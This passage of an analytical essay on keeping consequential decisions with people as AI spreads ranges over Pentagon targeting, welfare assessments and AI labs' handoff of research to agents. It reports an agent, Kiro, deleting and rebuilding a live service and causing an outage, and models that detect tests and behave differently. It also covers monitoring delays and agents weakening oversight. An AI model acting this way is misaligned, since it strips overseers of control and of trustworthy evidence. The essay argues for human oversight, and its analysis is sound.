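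The fullest account of what went wrong comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the officials blamed faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and the headline singles out AI although the article lists several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

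Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision.

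The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the public doesn't know who approved the strike, how long that person had, or whether anyone looked for a recent picture of the building. It is also unclear whether the strike depended on Maven, because the same outdated intelligence could have misled analysts working by hand. Amodei and Petraeus may be right that a human made the final decision, but that leaves these questions open. The answers would help show whether the blame belongs mainly to the person who approved the target or to those who cut the staff and set the pace.

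Maven's earlier record gives no reason to assume that human approval was enough. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased when the military introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in how often or where American forces attacked.

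### When the law counts a person as involved

Courts and regulators have begun to examine whether the person who signs off is really deciding. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, described earlier, the European Court of Justice counted a credit score as a decision partly because a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would face a gap in their legal protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

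The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's removal of drivers from its app over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court wasn't satisfied that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

British law now includes an explicit test of whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, says in its guidance on AI that a reviewer must take an active part, not just a token one. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and must weigh it up, considering all the available data and other relevant factors.

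Mr Doyle's officer would probably fail this test. She is competent and can formally refuse, but she can't consider a year of notes in the time she has. His assessment would then count as automated despite her signature. Because it uses his health data, the council would need his explicit consent or a law allowing it to automate the decision.

As in the earlier test on 100 old files, the council can't learn much about an officer's judgement from how often she agrees with the software. If the software is right in 98% of cases, an excellent officer will agree with it almost every time, and so will one who never opens a file. To tell them apart, the council has to look at the cases where the software is wrong.

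### Giving the reviewer a real decision

The council could start by having the officer spend most of her time on the files that propose cuts. Suppose ten of her 120 files propose a cut and the rest are renewals that nobody disputes. If she spends one minute on each renewal, she has 310 minutes left, or 31 minutes for each cut. That is enough to read the notes, but not to visit. The council should also admit that one minute is too short to review a renewal. It could openly let the software renew care, check a random sample, and use the 110 minutes it saves for visits.

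For the cuts, she should read the notes and write down her own number of hours before she sees the draft. This is probably only a partial defence, since most analysts in the coin-toss trial who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. But a written record at least shows her how often the software changes her mind, which she may not remember. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or make the best case for each option. With the second approach, the draft would argue for nine hours and for fourteen, and leave both boxes empty.

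She also needs to be able to refuse the cut without suffering for it. Keeping fourteen hours should take no more clicks or paperwork than cutting to nine, and her manager shouldn't count disagreements with the software against her. If she doesn't have time to judge a case, she needs a button that postpones the cut, so that Mr Doyle keeps his care in the meantime.

The council can test whether any of this works by planting errors. American airport security projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to measure how often screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories in the United States must test samples whose correct results the regulator knows but the laboratories don't. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same by slipping flawed proposals into the work and reporting how many their staff override. Companies already test their automated monitors this way, but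 none has published such a test of its human reviewers.

Suppose the council plants one wrong draft in every hundred files. An officer with 120 files a day would see 24 planted drafts in a month of twenty working days. If she catches six, her detection rate is 25%, though with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 47%. The council must also count how often she changes correct drafts, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. And it must stop the planted drafts before they affect anyone's care.

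Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. But that suspicion may also help reviewers catch errors, and so may seeing errors more often, since people often miss what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images like those from a baggage scanner missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

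The council can't use planted errors to detect the kind of influence found in the Anthropic trial, where neither option was an error. To test for it, the council could copy the trial with old files, so that the random assignment doesn't affect any resident's care. It would choose borderline cases, randomly show officers a draft supporting either nine hours or fourteen, and compare their decisions. If the officers mostly choose the number their draft supports, the software is making these judgements for them. The council should then give them more time and better drafts and test them again. If they still mostly follow the drafts, it should stop telling residents that an officer decides.

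## Whether limits survive competition and better machines

Mr Doyle's council can give its officer half an hour for each cut because it won't lose residents to a faster council. A company may not have that freedom. If a competitor drops the human step and answers in minutes, it can charge less and take the company's customers.

This is the second practical objection to reserving decisions for people. It has three premises:

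1. Human steps cost time and money.
2. Organisations that drop them gain an advantage over those that keep them.
3. Nothing binds all the rivals to keep them.

If all three are true, the limits will erode, even if every one of the rivals would prefer to keep them.

### Why faster machines increase the pressure

Suppose people do two hours of work in a ten-hour process, and AI cuts the other eight hours to six minutes.

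| | Other work | Human steps | Total | Human share of the time | Speed-up from dropping the human steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 20% | 1.25 times |
| After | 0.1 hours | 2 hours | 2.1 hours | 95% | 21 times |

The process is now 4.8 times faster, although the human steps take as long as before. Dropping those steps would once have brought a modest gain in speed, but it would now make the process another 21 times faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, a principle in computer engineering that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole.

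Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this happening to the company's programmers. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, and human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic cautions that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. In a test on old code, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Claude.ai.

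The table measures how long one job takes from start to finish, which isn't always what matters. If a company runs many jobs at once and hires more reviewers, it can finish as many as it likes even though each job waits two hours. Speed may also be worth very little. The council assesses Mr Doyle once a year, and he gains nothing if the assessment takes six minutes instead of two hours.

Sometimes people can check a result without checking the work. In September 2026 OpenAI settled a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, by running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote. Nobody has to read it, because a computer verified the proof. No program can similarly verify that nine hours of care are enough for Mr Doyle.

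Better machines weaken the case for human steps even where there is no competition. At the costs in the earlier calculation, an officer's review is worth paying for only while the software is wrong in more than about 0.67% of cases. If a new version is wrong in 0.5%, the council would lose money by reviewing its drafts and would need a reason other than accuracy to continue.

### Who pays for the mistakes

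Premise 2 depends on liability. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases, and review costs £20 per case and prevents an average of £60 of harm per case. Dropping the review loses a company £40 per case if it has to pay for all the harm it causes, but saves it £20 if it pays for none. The company breaks even if it pays for a third of the harm. Above that share, a rival that drops the review puts itself at a disadvantage, so no ban is needed.

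*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a case where the company paid. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that he had a clear loss with a single cause, and a tribunal that could hear his claim. Someone rejected by four companies that use the same hiring model may not even know she has a claim.

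The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. But its revised directive on defective products, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, covers software. That directive mainly helps people with injuries or damaged property, so it won't do much for the job applicant.

Liability can also preserve a human step in name only. If a compulsory review gives a company a legal defence, as Medsker and Virmani warn, the company has no reason to remove the reviewer, but it can still save money by giving her less time. Competition would then push reviewers toward the workload of the officer with 120 files a day.

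### Customers who want fewer limits

Customers could protect human decisions by paying more for them, as some patients might for a doctor who knows them. But customers may not notice what they are losing. Potentially disempowering conversations received high ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues, so a chatbot company that limited them might lose users to one that didn't.

A powerful customer can also demand that a company remove its limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

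Anthropic kept its restrictions and the customer turned to a rival, which fits premise 2. The limits themselves may have survived, because OpenAI said its agreement contained similar ones. Companies may find it easier to keep a restriction if their rivals have publicly committed to the same one. But such a restriction still leaves out systems like Maven, as the UN definition does.

### Rules that bind every rival

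A costly rule can survive competition. A haulage company would earn more if its drivers never rested, but European law limits driving hours at every company, and a device in each cab records them. The rule costs every company about the same, so none loses business by obeying it.

Professional licensing can have the same effect. In 2023 DoNotPay planned to have an AI system tell a defendant in traffic court, through an earpiece, what to say. It dropped the plan after officials of state bar associations warned that its founder could face prosecution for practising law without a licence. A competitor would have faced the same risk. But licensing bodies may be protecting their members' income as well as the public, so the fact that a limit survives doesn't show that it was a good one.

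Legislators can relax a rule when they worry about foreign competition. The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, arguing that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses. A delay keeps the rule on the books and may be worthwhile if nobody can follow it yet. But companies will build their hiring and credit systems in the meantime, and they will have an interest in delaying the rule again.

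Only agreements can bind rival countries. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors verify the destruction. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. Anthropic cites it as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a dangerous technology, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that a company can hide AI training far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. The states that met in Geneva in November haven't yet agreed even to make their rules on autonomous weapons binding.

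Premise 3 is therefore false for many decisions within a single country, but it is much closer to true for armies and for the companies that build the most advanced AI.

### AI companies and their own research

Limits are hard to maintain at AI companies because their product speeds up their own work, and each company fears that a rival's early lead could become permanent. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the gradual transfer of a company's AI research to its own AI agents. They divide the handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

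By November 2026 Claude was already writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agents' work for every day of human work. Software also does most of the reviewing. Anthropic's staff usually review about 50 records a week. At that pace they would need almost two years to review the 5,000 warnings that a serious incident might produce, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

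Decision-making has changed least. People still set the overall direction of research, and senior staff or safety committees make the "go/no-go" decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect the whole handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028.

By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude investigate how staff and agents carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

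"Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct them and approve the results. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude makes a quarter of the company's decisions. Pistillo and colleagues infer from it in their summary that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and model release decisions. The definition doesn't support this, and they say later in the report that people still make the consequential decisions. They have better support for their warning that an average can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task.

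Claude rated its own contribution, so outside checks would help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give independent evaluators access to its systems so that they can monitor such figures.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably because AI was helping to build them. The finding covers well-specified tasks and may not apply to messier ones. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

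METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but it means competition also makes limits harder to check. A company is less likely to keep a limit if it can't see whether its rivals are keeping theirs.

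### Whether people will keep setting the direction

Anthropic tested whether Claude could take over some of the judgement its researchers still exercise. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude was getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but it wasn't yet a better judge overall.

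If that changes, a company that lets AI choose its experiments could gain a lead, and others would feel pressure to follow. Anthropic's position illustrates the problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, and that one company pausing alone would mainly change who was in front. This may be true, but every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop.

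Premise 1 is weaker for go/no-go decisions than for everyday work, because go/no-go decisions are rare. If a training run takes three months, a committee that spends a week deciding whether to release the model adds about 8% to the total time, which the company can accept. But if AI shortens the run to a week, the same deliberation doubles the total time, and someone will ask whether the committee could decide in an afternoon.

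Some human steps also make AI systems less safe because they are slow. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A company could let software stop a suspicious run immediately and have a person decide whether to restart it. That would remove a delay without giving an agent permission to do anything dangerous, although an agent could still do harm by stopping useful safety research.

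### A public list of reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues want each company to disclose which decisions it will keep for people however capable its agents become. Anthropic has said that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't named them. The report suggests that an American government body draw up a common list of candidates, which could include:

- approving an expensive training run or scaling up an experiment;
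- putting a model to use inside the company or releasing it;
- weakening the oversight of agents;
- choosing which version of a model to develop further;
- delaying or pausing work because of a risk assessment;
- retiring or replacing a model.

Companies would also report how they make sure that the people who approve these decisions think for themselves, for example by planting errors for them to catch. They would also report any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

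The decision to weaken oversight may be the most important one to keep from AI systems, because an agent with that power could make the other limits meaningless. Limits also need to name decisions, not just the staff who usually make them. Medsker and Virmani describe a rule at Amazon that required two people's approval but applied only to human engineers. In December 2025 the company's coding agent Kiro, asked to fix a fault, deleted and rebuilt a live service, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon's rule failed there because nobody had extended it to agents, not because of competition.

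The proposal requires disclosure, so a company could comply by publishing a very short list. It would also let companies report to the government in confidence. A public list would do more to counter competitive pressure, because each company could see what its rivals had promised, and employees, investors and courts could hold companies to their promises. But unless someone verified the promises, a company might still suspect its rivals of breaking them.

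### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers fear the same process could happen to a whole society. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future through a series of small changes, without any AI system seizing power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

People influence society partly through votes and purchases, and partly because governments and companies need them. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army, and companies need workers, who can go on strike. If AI systems do more of this work, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect these effects to reinforce one another. For example, companies that need few workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that speed up automation. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even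 if they had agreed to every step.

Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people will have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. Suppose one consultant thinks through each report and another sends out whatever the chatbot drafts. If clients prefer the second because he is faster, more and more reports will express values that no person has considered, even though each report has a person's name on it.

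In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Jedlička argues that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only ever makes things worse, as if people would watch themselves lose power and do nothing. Borrowing a metaphor from a history of warfare, Jedlička compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Historically, people have organised against technologies they disliked and changed how others used them.

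Jedlička also thinks beliefs about AI could disrupt society before AI itself does. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their vote may start a political conflict years before AI could do either. This makes a smooth decline less likely, though not necessarily a good outcome.

The objection is right about the present. Australians who challenged Robodebt, for instance, got the scheme stopped and the debts cancelled. But resistance works through courts, elections and strikes, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that these could become ineffective. A strike by carers is a serious threat only while the council can't replace them. Jedlička's argument therefore gives a reason to expect people to resist, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do so while they can still succeed.

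Other critics suggest that people could live well on property and shares even if AI did all the work. That depends on courts and police continuing to protect the property of people who have little else to bargain with. Some also say that humanity can't lose control of its future because it never had it. No one has ever controlled history as a whole, but voters have dismissed governments and legislatures have changed bad laws. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, and on that view people can lose some control even if they never had full control.

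Nobody has shown that gradual disempowerment is likely, but the earlier warning about checking decisions one at a time also applies to whole services. A council could have good reasons to automate its care assessments, then its budget, then its replies to complaints, and end up with no official who understands enough to object to the next step.

### Whether "never" is the right word

A legislature can repeal even a permanent ban. In practice, a rule that people must "never" delegate a decision has no end date, and anyone who wants to change it has to win an argument first. The alternatives are a limit with a review date and one that ends when an AI system passes a test.

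A permanent ban works best against pressure that is strongest when people are least able to think clearly. During a crisis, a government may want to automate nuclear retaliation, and an AI company may want to drop its safety committee when a rival is about to overtake it. If the ban is temporary, each side will also prepare for the day it ends, and those preparations give its rivals a reason to hurry. A permanent ban reduces that incentive.

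It also makes sense to make a limit permanent when its purpose doesn't depend on how good the machine is. The clearest example is the rule, defended earlier, that people should not irrevocably give up the power to change a system's aims. If that rule turns out to be a mistake, people can still repeal it, and they will have lost only some benefits in the meantime.

But most decisions aren't like this. A permanent ban on AI diagnosis would harm patients if AI became better than every doctor, and the ban's supporters would have to explain to those patients why the principle justified that harm.

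A review date is useful when nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do in a few years, or how people will feel about them. It makes someone check whether the reasons for a limit still hold, and it gives opponents a chance to argue for changing the limit instead of ignoring it. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing.

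Reviews on fixed dates can come too late, however. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, the tasks would be eight times as long after one year and 512 times as long after three. The rule should also say what happens if the reviewers miss the date, because if the limit lapses automatically, anyone who wants it gone only has to delay the review.

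A limit that ends with a test is the most responsive of the three. If people keep a decision only because the machine makes too many mistakes, they should give it up once the machine makes few enough, and everyone can know the threshold in advance. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system works without them.

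Choosing a good test is hard. Even if the doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, or 12,000 mistakes in a million renewals. A test result also applies only to the version tested, so the limit should return when the supplier makes a major change or the error rate rises. Pistillo and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, which makes a pass weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

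The test can also measure people's ability to oversee the machine rather than the machine's own performance. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. A company would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. This avoids a weakness of ordinary tests, under which a more capable model gets more freedom even if nobody can oversee it.

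Pachocki would base the limits partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could presumably make a model much more capable during that stage without crossing the limit. Somebody also has to decide whether a company has reached a milestone. If the company decides for itself, it will be judging its own readiness while its rivals catch up.

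Mr Doyle's council could use all three kinds of limit. It could let software renew undisputed care once it had passed a test on old cases, and suspend that permission if monthly audits found too many mistakes. It could require an officer's visit before any cut and reconsider that rule every two years with residents taking part. It could also refuse any contract that took away the councillors' power to change what home care is for, however good the software was.
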